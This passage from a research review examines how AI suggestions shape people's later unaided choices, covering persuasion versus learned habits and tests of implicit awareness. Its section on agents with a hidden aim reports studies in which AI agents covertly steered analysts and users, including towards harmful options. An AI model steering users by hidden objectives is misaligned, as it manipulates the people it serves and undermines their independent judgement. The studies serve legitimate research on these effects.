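Two well-known studies outside the laboratory also concern skill rather than copying. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school mathematics classes an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to tutor them, or no AI. A few minutes later, the students took an exam without help. Classes with the ordinary chatbot scored 14 percentage points higher in practice than classes without AI, but 5 points lower in the exam. Classes with the tutor scored 36 points higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

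The study involved only 44 classrooms, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that the 5-point loss was no longer statistically significant when they used methods suited to such a small number. Their 95 per cent interval ran from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The large improvement during practice remained clear, as did the lack of any matching improvement in the exam.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reported that after doctors began routinely using AI, they detected fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without it. The study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. The drop could mean that the doctors had become worse at recognising adenomas, searched less carefully or needed stronger evidence before acting. Copying an AI that draws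 attention to possible growths would more likely have raised the detection rate.

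## Telling learned carry-over from persuasion

If people still lean towards an AI's earlier suggestions after an investigator has allowed for chance and skill, the AI may have convinced them. That can still be carry-over, since they would have chosen differently without the suggestions, but it arises differently from learned carry-over. People who accepted an argument can usually state it, check it and drop it if it turns out to be wrong, while those who absorbed a pattern from dozens of suggestions may have no argument to check.

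### What each explanation predicts

Persuasion needs reasons, emphasis or authority. Carry-over can also arise when people learn a preference, a rule or a threshold from an AI's repeated bare suggestions. Below, "learned carry-over" means this kind of effect, which would occur even if the AI never gave a reason.

The two explanations predict different results when an investigator changes one feature of an experiment:

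| Change to the experiment | If persuasion explains the later choices | If learning from repetition explains them |
|---|---|---|
| The AI suggests answers but gives no reasons | Effect shrinks | Effect stays about the same |
| People read the reasons but see no suggestions | Effect stays about the same | Effect disappears |
| The AI makes many more bare suggestions | Little change | Effect grows |
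| People find out that the reasons were false | Effect shrinks | Effect stays about the same |
| New cases look similar, but the reasons don't apply to them | No effect | Effect continues |

Few real results will match one column throughout, because the same person can both accept an argument and pick up a habit.

In the tissue-sample experiments, the AI gave no reasons for its labels, so arguments can't have led people to repeat its errors, but trust in the AI's authority could have. TecnoAndroid describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, released in July 2026, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. When they saw an AI's suggestion, which was deliberately wrong, they said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, and their confidence nearly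 doubled. These results show people following a suggestion immediately, not carrying it over to later decisions, but they do show how much weight people can give to an AI's suggestion.

Glickman and Sharot's experiment on faces gives a rough idea of how much the label "AI" matters. When people believed the AI's answers came from another person, their first judgements shifted about 60 per cent as far as when they believed the answers came from an AI. More than half of the shift therefore didn't depend on the AI's reputation, although another person's opinion carries some authority too.

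Something with no authority can also influence a decision. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the number they had rolled. The roll provided no argument or legal expertise. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. It is not carry-over, because it affects the decision at hand, but it is a reason not to assume that every effect of a suggestion is persuasion.

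### Suggestions with and without arguments

The most direct design separates the suggestions from the arguments by giving people one, both or neither. For the AI that wrongly classifies every grainy kidney ultrasound as obstructed, the argument could be that the older scanner blurs the edge of the kidney and hides the swelling, so a grainy image should count as obstructed unless it is clearly normal. Four groups look at the same ultrasounds. One group sees only the AI's labels, one reads only the argument as a plain passage of text, one gets both, and one gets neither. A week later, everyone classifies new images alone. The table gives invented figures for how often each group calls a grainy image of a healthy kidney obstructed.

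| | No argument | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 10% | 18% |
| Suggestions | 24% | 35% |

The argument alone adds 8 points and the suggestions alone add 14. Together they add 25, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. An investigator who compared only the group that got both (bottom right) with the group that got neither (top left) could have attributed all 25 points to persuasion, or all of them to learning.

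Sample size limits what this design can establish. Suppose each group has 100 people, and individual error rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, close to the spread in the second tissue-sample experiment. The standard error of a difference between two groups is then about 4.2 points, so the 14-point effect of the labels would be clear and the 8-point effect of the text would be borderline. The estimate of the extra 3 points would have a standard error of 6 points. Detecting that effect reliably would take more than 3,000 people in each group, so few investigators will be able to tell whether arguments and suggestions reinforce each other.

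Plain text also differs from an AI's argument because it lacks the AI's authority, usually appears only once, and doesn't arrive at the moment of decision. To isolate the effect of authority, an investigator can show everyone the same text and vary only the name of its source. To isolate the effect of repetition, the investigator can show the text beside every grainy image, as long as it gives only the general argument, because an answer for that image would make it a suggestion.

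### Measuring belief, and testing where the argument stops

Persuasion should change what people believe, so the investigator can ask them how likely a grainy image is to contain an obstruction, once straight after the exposure and again just before the later test. If exposed people make more errors on grainy images but give the same estimate as the control group, that counts against persuasion. If their estimates rise at first and return to normal a week later while the errors remain, persuasion may have started the errors but no longer explains them well.

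But a change in belief doesn't establish persuasion. People who have learned to call grainy images obstructed may notice themselves doing it and conclude that they must think grain is a bad sign. Asking people about their beliefs can also prompt them to think about the argument before the test, so it is safer to ask only a random half.

Testing people on new cases separates learning from persuasion better if the argument has a clear limit. The argument about the older scanner concerns blurred edges, so the later test could include images that are grainy for another reason, such as file compression, but show the edge of the kidney sharply. Someone relying on the argument has no reason to treat those images differently, while someone who has linked grain to obstruction will misread them too. The group that read only the text serves as a check. If its members also misread the compressed images,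 people are applying the argument beyond its limit, and errors on those images are no longer evidence of learning.

### Where the line blurs

People who remember an AI's argument can still act on it long after they stop using the AI. Suppose a navigation app tells a driver that the river route saves six minutes, and a month later she takes that route because she remembers the claim. This is carry-over caused by persuasion. If she takes the route even though she knows that roadworks have since made it slower, the claimed time saving no longer explains her choice.

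She may also remember only the conclusion. People often retain an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, and refuting an argument she can't recall won't change her mind. Her behaviour would then look just like a preference learned from repetition, particularly if source confusion, described earlier, had led her to think of the river route as her own idea. Investigators who test people only after a long delay will have trouble telling persuasion from learned preference, so they need to measure belief at the start as well.

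People also supply their own reasons. A clinician who keeps seeing the AI label grainy images "obstructed" may work out an explanation and convince herself, even though the AI gave no reason. Showing one option and not the other also emphasises it. The four-group design measures what the arguments add to the suggestions, but it can't remove all persuasion from the group that saw only labels.

Awareness doesn't distinguish learned carry-over from persuasion either, because an argument can change someone's opinion without their noticing, and someone can knowingly pick up a habit from an AI. Studies need to test separately whether people know what influenced them.

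### Open and covert recommendations

*The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) is an early comparison of persuasion with and without an open recommendation. In four experiments, participants saw fictitious political candidates or potential romantic partners and said whom they would vote for or want to meet. In the explicit version, a supposed algorithm recommended some of the candidates or partners as a good match. In the covert version, it instead showed some of the photographs more often, which made those faces more familiar.

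Explicit recommendation influenced the political choices, and covert exposure influenced the dating choices. Agudo and Matute conclude that the more effective style depends on the kind of decision. This is plausible, since people may want expert help with a vote but prefer to trust their own feelings about a date. But the study tested each combination of style and subject in a separate experiment, and a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another are not good evidence that the effects differ. A single experiment that randomised both style and subject would test the conclusion properly.

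The covert version is the closer of the two to learned carry-over, because the extra photographs neither recommended a choice nor gave a reason for one. It resembles value shaping, in which each appearance of an option raises its value a little. However, people chose among the same faces that the algorithm had favoured, soon after seeing them. The experiments did not test whether people would also prefer new faces of the same type, as they would if they had learned a rule.

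### Writing assistants that shift opinions

An AI that completes people's sentences gives them suggestions and arguments at once, because a suggested sentence about a public issue usually contains a reason for a view. The first large experiment of this kind used a language model that is now old. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that either favoured or opposed social media, and others wrote without AI. Those with the assistant were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's view. In a survey, they were also significantly more likely to say they held that view.

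The paragraphs show immediate following, because the suggestions appeared while people were writing. The survey answers are closer to carry-over, because people gave their opinions after the suggestions had stopped.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in March 2026) extended the work to more issues in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included whether schools should use standardised tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, people who had used the biased assistant held attitudes closer to its position. The shift was about half a point on a scale from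 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

The researchers also had some participants read similar material as ordinary text instead of receiving it as suggestions from the writing assistant. The suggestions shifted attitudes more, so the information in them can't be the whole explanation. Something about seeing an argument offered as one's own possible next sentence made it more effective.

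That extra effect could have arisen because people read the suggestions more attentively than the text, felt committed to a sentence after accepting it, or saw the assistant's position more often. Only the last resembles learning from repetition. Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text, which counts against commitment as the full explanation. However, people chose whether to accept it, so those who did not may have differed from the rest to begin with, and they had still read the suggestions.

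Requarth reports that most participants noticed neither the bias in the suggestions nor its effect on them, and that many called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Text that argues for a position is a clear case of persuasion even if the reader doesn't recognise it, so the participants' lack of awareness doesn't show that they learned something without realising it.

Neither a warning about the assistant's bias before the task nor a debriefing afterwards reduced the shift. This weakens one of the tests in the table above. The test relies on persuaded people returning to their earlier view when they find out that the source was biased, so an effect that persists suggests learning. Here the effect persisted even though argument had probably caused much of it. People may have kept their new opinion because the arguments still seemed good to them, which is reasonable, since a biased source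 can give a valid argument. A better test would refute the argument itself instead of discrediting the AI.

Requarth describes a similar result from a 1997 experiment, in which B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Some players knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played. They still rated their own performance higher, and thought the computer was more competent, than people who received neutral feedback did.

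### Analysts and an agent with an assigned preference

The writing experiments tested members of the public giving opinions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial with professionals making technical decisions. Fifty people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The synthetic data described a fictional farming cooperative that offered some members an advisory programme. The analysts had to estimate how much the programme helped and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it.

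Each analyst had to make four methodological decisions on which competent people could disagree. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate of agreement for each decision.

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
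| Weighting | By production, or each farm equally | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed over time, while a levels adjustment compares their final outcomes after accounting for other differences between them.

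For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not to misrepresent the data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts were not told about the instructions, and none of them guessed.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time on average. The baseline is 50 per cent because a coin had picked the option. The researchers' registered measure was how much the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing a given option. The change was 72 percentage points, since on average an option was chosen 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent when the agent opposed it. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72 per cent of the decisions. In the other 28 per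 cent, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and the agent happened to favour that option half the time.

Some analysts stated a view before the agent gave its own. They switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them. The 6 per cent is a useful baseline because people sometimes change their minds without opposition. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent spoke first in 77 per cent of cases, so these percentages probably rest on only a few dozen decisions. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points is hard to attribute to chance.

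### Whether the agent persuaded them

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. Among those who answered, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any of their answers. Just over half of those who rated the final recommendation considered it more their own than the agent's. Yet the agent influenced them about as much as it influenced those who gave it more of the credit.

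The repeated arguments suggest persuasion but don't prove it. One analyst might choose yield per hectare because the agent's case for it was convincing, while another might accept it to save time and repeat the agent's reasoning later, when asked for reasons in a questionnaire. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because in 39 per cent of decisions the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open, writing that the analysts may have been "persuaded or went along".

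The low figure for mentioning the agent is also weaker evidence than it looks. The analysts had to explain why they had chosen an option, and people naturally do that by giving a reason without saying where they got it. Analysts who left the agent out had not necessarily forgotten it or been hiding it.

Every agent argued for its option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. It would have helped if half the agents had named their option without giving an argument. The difference in influence between the two halves would then have measured persuasion by argument, and any influence from the agents that gave no argument would have come from their authority, from emphasis or from convenience.

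Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. TecnoAndroid objects that accepting a methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement, which is fair for any single decision. But an equally sound argument for the opposite option would have persuaded most of the same people, so we can't infer much from their choices about what they would have concluded by themselves.

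### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. The registered analysis, which also counted recommendations to postpone and adjusted for some participant characteristics, estimated the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid notes that this test was one-tailed and that the unadjusted version gave a p-value of 0.037. A one-tailed p-value of 0.069 implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly −6 to +40 points, so the trial neither establishes an effect nor rules out a large one.

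By that stage the analysts had their own results, and the task set the threshold for extending the programme at a productivity gain of 3 to 4 per cent. This left less for the agent to argue about. But those results depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the options that the coin had assigned to the agent correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

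Earlier suggestions affected a later choice, which resembles carry-over, but the influence may have passed through the spreadsheet rather than the person. An analyst who had never used the agent might well have made the same recommendation if given the same estimate and threshold. The four decisions on method were immediate following, because people made them while the agent was arguing for one side. Nobody then worked without it, so the trial can't show whether the agent's influence lasted beyond the hour.

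A short follow-up would test that by having the same analysts analyse a different dataset alone a week later, with the same four choices. If the agent had no lasting influence, their choices would match its old preferences half the time on average. Each preference was set by a separate coin toss, so the 200 comparisons (50 people with four choices each) would then be independent, and the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Agreement of 60 per cent would be good evidence of carry-over. If agreement were just as high among analysts whose agents had given no arguments, persuasion by argument could not be the main cause.

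The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences so that they could measure the result. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after 17 people had started. A further 11 analysts worked without the agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Those 11 chose to work without the agent and were less experienced on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors.

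Ordinary agents favour some options even when no one assigns them a side. Without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. In everyday use, an investigator would therefore see analysts agreeing with an agent that nearly always suggests the same thing, and could not tell whether it had influenced them or they already preferred those options.

### Agents with a hidden aim

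Claude Code had instructions to be honest. Researchers usually call persuasion manipulative when the persuader deliberately undermines honesty or the other person's freedom to decide. An experiment with 233 people compared three AI agents that discussed hypothetical financial and emotional decisions, such as a purchase or how to resolve a conflict. A neutral agent aimed only to benefit the user. A second agent had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a particular option, and a third had the same kind of objective and could also use a set of established psychological tactics. Both agents with a hidden objective moved people towards harmful options more often than the neutral agent did, and the tactics seemed to add little.

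The comparison between the last two agents is the useful part for studying carry-over, because they had the same aim but used different means of persuasion. A study could use the same approach to compare an agent that argues for an option with one that only keeps suggesting it. The experiment looked at decisions that people had just discussed with the agent, so it measured persuasion, not what people learn from suggestions over many cases.

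### How long persuasion lasts

Persuasion can last for months, so an investigator can't identify learned habits just by waiting to see what effect remains. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment on myths about psychology, more than half of the effect of a conversation with an AI remained two months later. A textbook passage also had a lasting effect, so such durability is not unique to chatbots. The AI conversation gave evidence for a correct view, and the effect of a weak argument for a false one may not last as long.

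The tissue-sample experiments, which are the best evidence for learning from bare suggestions, tested people within minutes of the suggestions. There is currently better evidence that persuasion by an AI can last for months than that learned carry-over can last for a day. If an AI gave an argument for an option and someone still favours that option two months later, the remembered argument is therefore the more likely explanation. To attribute the choice to repetition, an investigator would need a group that saw only bare suggestions and still showed the effect after two months.

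## Testing whether the learning is implicit

People may still be aware of a habit they pick up from bare suggestions. A clinician who calls grainy ultrasounds obstructed may know that she learned to do this from an AI. Her learning is implicit only if she did not intend it and cannot report what she learned.

Researchers often conclude that learning was implicit because participants say afterwards that they noticed nothing. This is weak evidence, because people forget what they noticed, keep vague suspicions to themselves and may not like to admit that a machine swayed them. The result also depends on how awareness is measured. In *Implicit Learning of True and False Belief Sequences*, 18 people did a task that contained a hidden sequence. On a recognition test afterwards they were right 47 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give, so by that measure they were unaware. But 11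 of them said they had noticed something, and ten of those said it was a pattern. The 11 scored 49 per cent on the recognition test, which is also close to chance.

### Four things a person may not know

People may be unaware of the AI's suggestions, of the bias in them, of their effect, or of what they learned from them. The table uses the example of an AI that wrongly labels every grainy ultrasound "obstructed".

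| What the clinician doesn't know | How this could happen | What to ask her |
|---|---|---|
| That the AI made suggestions | The program lists "obstructed" first for these images, and she thinks the order is fixed | Did the program favour any answer? |
| That the suggestions were biased | She sees wrong labels but never connects them with grain | On what kinds of image was the AI wrong? |
| That they changed her choices | She knows the AI misread grainy images but believes she ignored it | How many of these images would you have called obstructed before you used the AI? |
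| What she learned | She knows her judgement has shifted but not which feature she is responding to | Which of these two images would the AI have called obstructed? |

Only the last row directly concerns implicit learning. If the clinician concludes that grain is a sign of obstruction, and says so when asked, she may not know that the AI was biased. Her learning was still explicit because she can state the rule, even though the rule is wrong. An investigator should also ask whether people tried to work out how the AI classified images, because learning on purpose is not implicit even when the result is hard to put into words.

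### Testing the right knowledge with a sensitive test

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets two conditions for a test of awareness. The information criterion requires the test to cover the knowledge that actually changed people's behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires it to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, including knowledge people hold with little confidence. Shanks and St. John reviewed several kinds of learning experiment and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning.

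Reber's experiment with letter strings fails the information criterion if participants had consciously learned letter pairs, because he asked them about the grammar rather than the pairs. An AI study could go wrong in the same way. If grainy images also tend to be darker, the clinician may have consciously learned to call dark images obstructed, and she would truthfully deny using grain. The investigator should therefore vary grain and darkness separately to find out which one she responds to, then test what she knows about it.

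To meet the sensitivity criterion, the investigator can show people the images from the later test again and ask what the AI would have said about each. An image is a better reminder than an open question, and this method provides one question for each choice. People can guess many of the AI's answers just by judging the images correctly, so the control group should answer too, and the most informative images are those on which the AI was wrong.

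Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that psychologists had exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions because their tests of awareness were inadequate. They recommended testing awareness as soon as possible after the choice, before people forget. Early questions can make people suspicious, so an AI study could ask them of a random half of the participants and check whether that half then chooses differently from the rest.

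### Guesses and confidence

Someone counts as aware on the tests above if she correctly identifies the AI's answer, even if she feels that she is only guessing. The psychologists Dienes and Berry instead treat knowledge as implicit when people do not know that they have it. Under the guessing criterion, people have implicit knowledge if they beat the baseline on answers they believe are guesses. Under the zero-correlation criterion, they have it if they are no more confident when right than when wrong.

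To apply the guessing criterion, researchers would ask participants to mark whether each unaided answer was a guess. Suppose the exposed group repeats the AI's error on 24 per cent of the grainy images for which they say they guessed, and the control group makes that error on 12 per cent of theirs. The difference would suggest that the AI had influenced answers that felt like guesses. But a cautious person may say "guess" when she has a hunch, so it helps to let people bet small sums on their answers. Someone who bets more on some "guesses" than on others, and tends to win the larger bets, had hunches she didn't report.

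The zero-correlation criterion can mistake explicit learning for implicit learning when the AI has a planted error. Someone who has consciously adopted the AI's rule will be confident and wrong, so her confidence may not track her accuracy even though she could state the rule. The investigator should instead ask how confident she is that the AI would have given the same answer. If she is no more confident when her answer matches the AI's hidden suggestion, she doesn't know when she is following the AI.

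### Using and then avoiding the AI's answers

Larry Jacoby introduced process dissociation in 1991 to separate deliberate memory from influences that people cannot control. In an AI study, people would first work with an AI that favours one of four acceptable options for each kind of case. They would then decide new cases without the AI. The researchers would ask them to choose the option the AI would have suggested in some cases, and any other option in the rest. Whenever people couldn't tell what the AI would have suggested, they would choose whichever option came to mind.

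Let C be the probability that someone consciously knows the AI's option and can act on that knowledge. Let A be the probability that the option comes to mind anyway. Then:

share choosing the AI's option when told to use it = C + (1 − C) × A

share choosing it when told to avoid it = (1 − C) × A

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C, and A follows:

C = use − avoid

A = avoid / (1 − C)

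These are invented results:

| | Told to use the AI's option | Told to avoid it | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 70% | 30% | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 |
| Control group | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.25 |

In 40 per cent of cases, people in the exposed group can identify the AI's option and choose or avoid it at will. In the other cases, they choose it half the time, twice as often as people who never saw a suggestion. By this calculation, the suggestions had both a conscious and an automatic effect.

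The formulas assume that the two influences are independent, which may be false. Suppose C and A are both 0.7 for half the group, and C is 0.1 and A is 0.3 for the other half. The group's combined results would be 64 and 24 per cent, which give an estimate of 0.4 for A, although its true average is 0.5.

A simpler comparison doesn't need this assumption. When told to avoid the AI's option, the exposed group still chose it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the control group. Conscious knowledge of the AI's option should have made them choose it less often. But if one in ten exposed people had missed the change of instruction and kept using the AI's options, the rest would have chosen them only about 26 per cent of the time, barely more than the control group. The investigator should therefore include some cases where everyone knows the AI's option, to check that people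 are following the instruction.

Process dissociation measures control, which is not quite the same as awareness. A clinician may realise that she is answering as the AI would and still find it hard to stop.

### Awareness tests that are too small

Vadillo and colleagues' review of contextual cuing is relevant to null results in general. They found no significant awareness in 78.5 per cent of the tests they examined, but the figure should have been about 95 per cent if nobody had been aware. The median sample was 16 people, whereas a test would need 84 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting awareness of the average size they estimated, 0.31 standard deviations.

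The tests also had few trials, rarely more than 40, whereas researchers usually measured the learning itself over more than 500. In one experiment, an awareness test gave a non-significant result with 24 trials but a significant one with 96. A low score may also mean that people consciously know only a little. Vadillo and colleagues simulated people who recognised just two of 12 repeated displays and guessed about the rest. The simulated awareness effect was only 0.44 standard deviations, before adding any further measurement error.

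A Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, can provide evidence for a lack of awareness. Most of the 96 results that Vadillo and colleagues could analyse this way favoured no awareness, but none did so strongly. Some of the other results strongly favoured awareness. The review therefore gives good reason to distrust the usual null result, but it doesn't prove that everyone in these experiments was aware.

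Showing that a particular person is unaware takes far more questions. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, calculated how many two-option questions would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting someone's awareness. If the person can answer 80 per cent correctly, 23 questions are enough. The number rises to 213 at 60 per cent and 866 at 55 per cent.

Group averages can also hide a few aware people. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* proposes testing whether all participants are unaware, and in simulations this test detected small numbers of aware people better than the usual tests. This test would suit AI studies. In the tissue-sample experiments, some people repeated the AI's error often and others hardly at all, so a few aware people could account for much of the carry-over.

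### Picking out the "unaware" participants

When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers often select the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test and look for learning among them. In *Regressive research*, David Shanks explains why this fails. Each score combines a person's true awareness with measurement error, so the lowest scorers include many people who knew something but were unlucky on the test. Their expected true awareness is:

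expected true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose that 0 means no awareness, the group's mean is 1 and the reliability is 0.5. People who score 0 then have an expected true score of 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5, which is half the group's mean. If carry-over came only from awareness, and each unit of awareness added 10 percentage points, this "unaware" group would still show 5 points of carry-over.

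Shanks checked this on an experiment with 40 people. Fourteen of them scored at or below chance on the first half of an awareness test, yet showed a strong learning effect. On the second half, nine of the 14 did better and two did worse, and the group's average rose by 8 percentage points. The test's reliability was only 0.37. Shanks recommends selecting people on one set of questions, such as the odd-numbered ones, and estimating their awareness from the rest. Designing the experiment so that nobody needs to be excluded is better still.

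Matching people from two groups on their scores causes a similar problem. Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024), in *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, simulated two groups with true averages of 60 and 40 and a reliability of 0.5. Among people who scored between 48 and 52, the two groups' true averages were still 54.9 and 44.9. Exposed and control participants who get the same score on an awareness test, or who both call an answer a guess, may therefore differ in what they know, which weakens the guessing criterion in particular.

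Lee and colleagues also ran a memory experiment in which people confidently judged some words to be new, including some they had seen before. When the researchers then paired old and new words from this set, people picked the old one about 65 per cent of the time. This suggests they had some memory of the old words, even though they had called both words new with the same confidence.

### Replies from defenders

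Yaron and colleagues accept that selecting unaware people can produce false results, but they argue that low reliability does not necessarily mean the test is bad. If everyone is unaware, there are no real differences in awareness to measure, and even a good test will have a reliability near zero. The group's mean will also be at chance, so the formula above will correctly give an expected awareness of zero.

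The formula can also be wrong when a group mixes two kinds of people. Suppose half have a true awareness of 0 and half have 2, and the test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is again 1 and the reliability 0.5, but the expected true awareness of someone who scores 0 is about 0.24, not the 0.5 the formula gives. About 88 per cent of the people with that score would be unaware. An investigator with a small sample usually can't tell whether the group is mixed in this way, so some correction is still necessary.

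Yaron and colleagues propose a correction that simulates how large an effect could arise merely because some aware people were misclassified as unaware. When they applied it to published experiments on unconscious processing, two of the five positive results remained, compared with one or none under other corrections. This supports some unconscious processing, though less than the original papers reported.

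*Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles* also argues that misclassifying people's awareness matters only if partial awareness can produce the behaviour being studied. This is a fair reply when the task requires full awareness. It helps less with AI suggestions, because a vague sense that "these usually come back obstructed" would be enough to change a clinician's answer.

Defenders of implicit learning can also say that a good score on an awareness test may come from gut feeling rather than conscious knowledge. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* concedes this but objects to its selective use. If unconscious knowledge can raise scores, researchers can't dismiss a high score while treating a low one as proof of unconscious learning.

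Paul Reber (2013) attributes the dispute to researchers defining implicit memory by what it lacks, either conscious awareness or dependence on the medial temporal lobe, the brain region that supports ordinary conscious memory. Both definitions require proving a negative, which is difficult. Reber considers definitions based on brain systems precise, but acknowledges that they give little direct insight into how implicit and conscious memory work. Applying them to AI users would also be hard without brain imaging or patients with amnesia.

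Lee and colleagues describe a result that sceptics of implicit learning would find difficult to explain: awareness and behaviour moving in opposite directions. In an AI study, one type of exposure might leave people less aware of the AI's bias than another, but with more carry-over. A single store of conscious knowledge would not normally produce this pattern. However, people who are aware of the bias may deliberately resist it, which would produce the same pattern without any implicit learning.

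### Grading the AI studies

Participants in these four studies could all see that they were working with an AI, but what else they knew varied by study.

| Study | Noticed the bias? | Noticed the effect on themselves? | Could report what they had learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, tissue samples, Experiment 2 | 58% reported errors in the AI's advice | Asked only whether they had relied on the AI | Not tested |
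| Glickman and Sharot, moving dots | Rated each algorithm's accuracy | Rated the biased algorithm as less influential than the accurate one | Not tested |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, writing assistants | Most did not | Most did not | Yes, they stated their new opinions |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues, data analysts | Nobody guessed the agent's instructions | 15% mentioned the agent | Yes, 77% repeated one of its arguments |

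In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the 42 per cent who did not report errors could account for all the carry-over, since the exposed group misclassified only 18 per cent of the planted-error samples after losing the AI. That is less likely in the third experiment, where 80.7 per cent of participants reported errors and the group that started with the AI later misclassified 33 per cent of these samples without it. If both groups noticed errors equally often, the people who noticed none could account for at most 19 of those 33 percentage points, so some participants must have known that the AI made mistakes and still repeated them.

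Participants may not have known which samples the AI got wrong. The researchers asked about errors only in general and only at the end, so the answers don't show whether people could have described the pattern in the AI's errors. Someone who had consciously decided to call borderline samples positive would have given the same answers as someone whose threshold had shifted without their noticing. Asking people to predict the AI's label for new samples would have helped to distinguish these two cases.

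Glickman and Sharot say more directly that people were unaware of how strongly the biased algorithm affected them. After the dot task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They rated the accurate algorithm about a point higher than the biased one, although the researchers calculated that the two had influenced them equally. One of their calculations divided each person's change in bias by that person's original bias, and this ratio is unstable because the original bias was close to zero on average.

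The biased algorithm had moved people's estimates by only about two points on a 100-point scale, so a low rating of its influence was defensible. Participants had also decided how much weight to give each algorithm in a joint answer, and may have been thinking of that weight when they rated the algorithms' influence. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that people underestimate a biased algorithm's influence relative to an accurate one's. It doesn't meet the information criterion for implicit learning, because the researchers never asked people whether their own estimates had shifted to the right.

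Participants in the writing-assistant experiments and the analyst trial could state the opinion or argument they had taken from the AI, so at most they didn't notice that it came from the AI or that it was slanted.

None of these four studies used process dissociation or tested whether people could identify the AI's pattern. The medical students' ratings of how far they had followed the AI tended to rise with their later errors, which suggests they were partly aware of its influence. The studies still support the claim that people often fail to recognise how an AI has influenced them. Implicit learning from AI suggestions remains plausible, particularly when people shift a threshold they have never put into words, but these experiments do not show that it happens.

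## Reducing unwanted carry-over

A remedy can stop people from following an AI's mistakes without stopping them from making the same mistakes later. Suppose a program makes a clinician confirm every diagnosis. She may reject more of the AI's wrong labels, but she has still seen "obstructed" above a hundred grainy ultrasounds, and in value shaping, seeing a suggestion is enough to change a later choice. Conversely, people may follow an AI to save effort while it is on and return to their own judgement once it is off. Researchers therefore have to measure unaided choices to find out whether a remedy reduces carry-over.

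### Warnings about AI errors

Vicente and Matute did this with their tissue-sample task in three preregistered experiments published in April 2026. The table shows how often people misclassified the one kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read about AI errors | People | With AI on | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
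| 1 | Nothing | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
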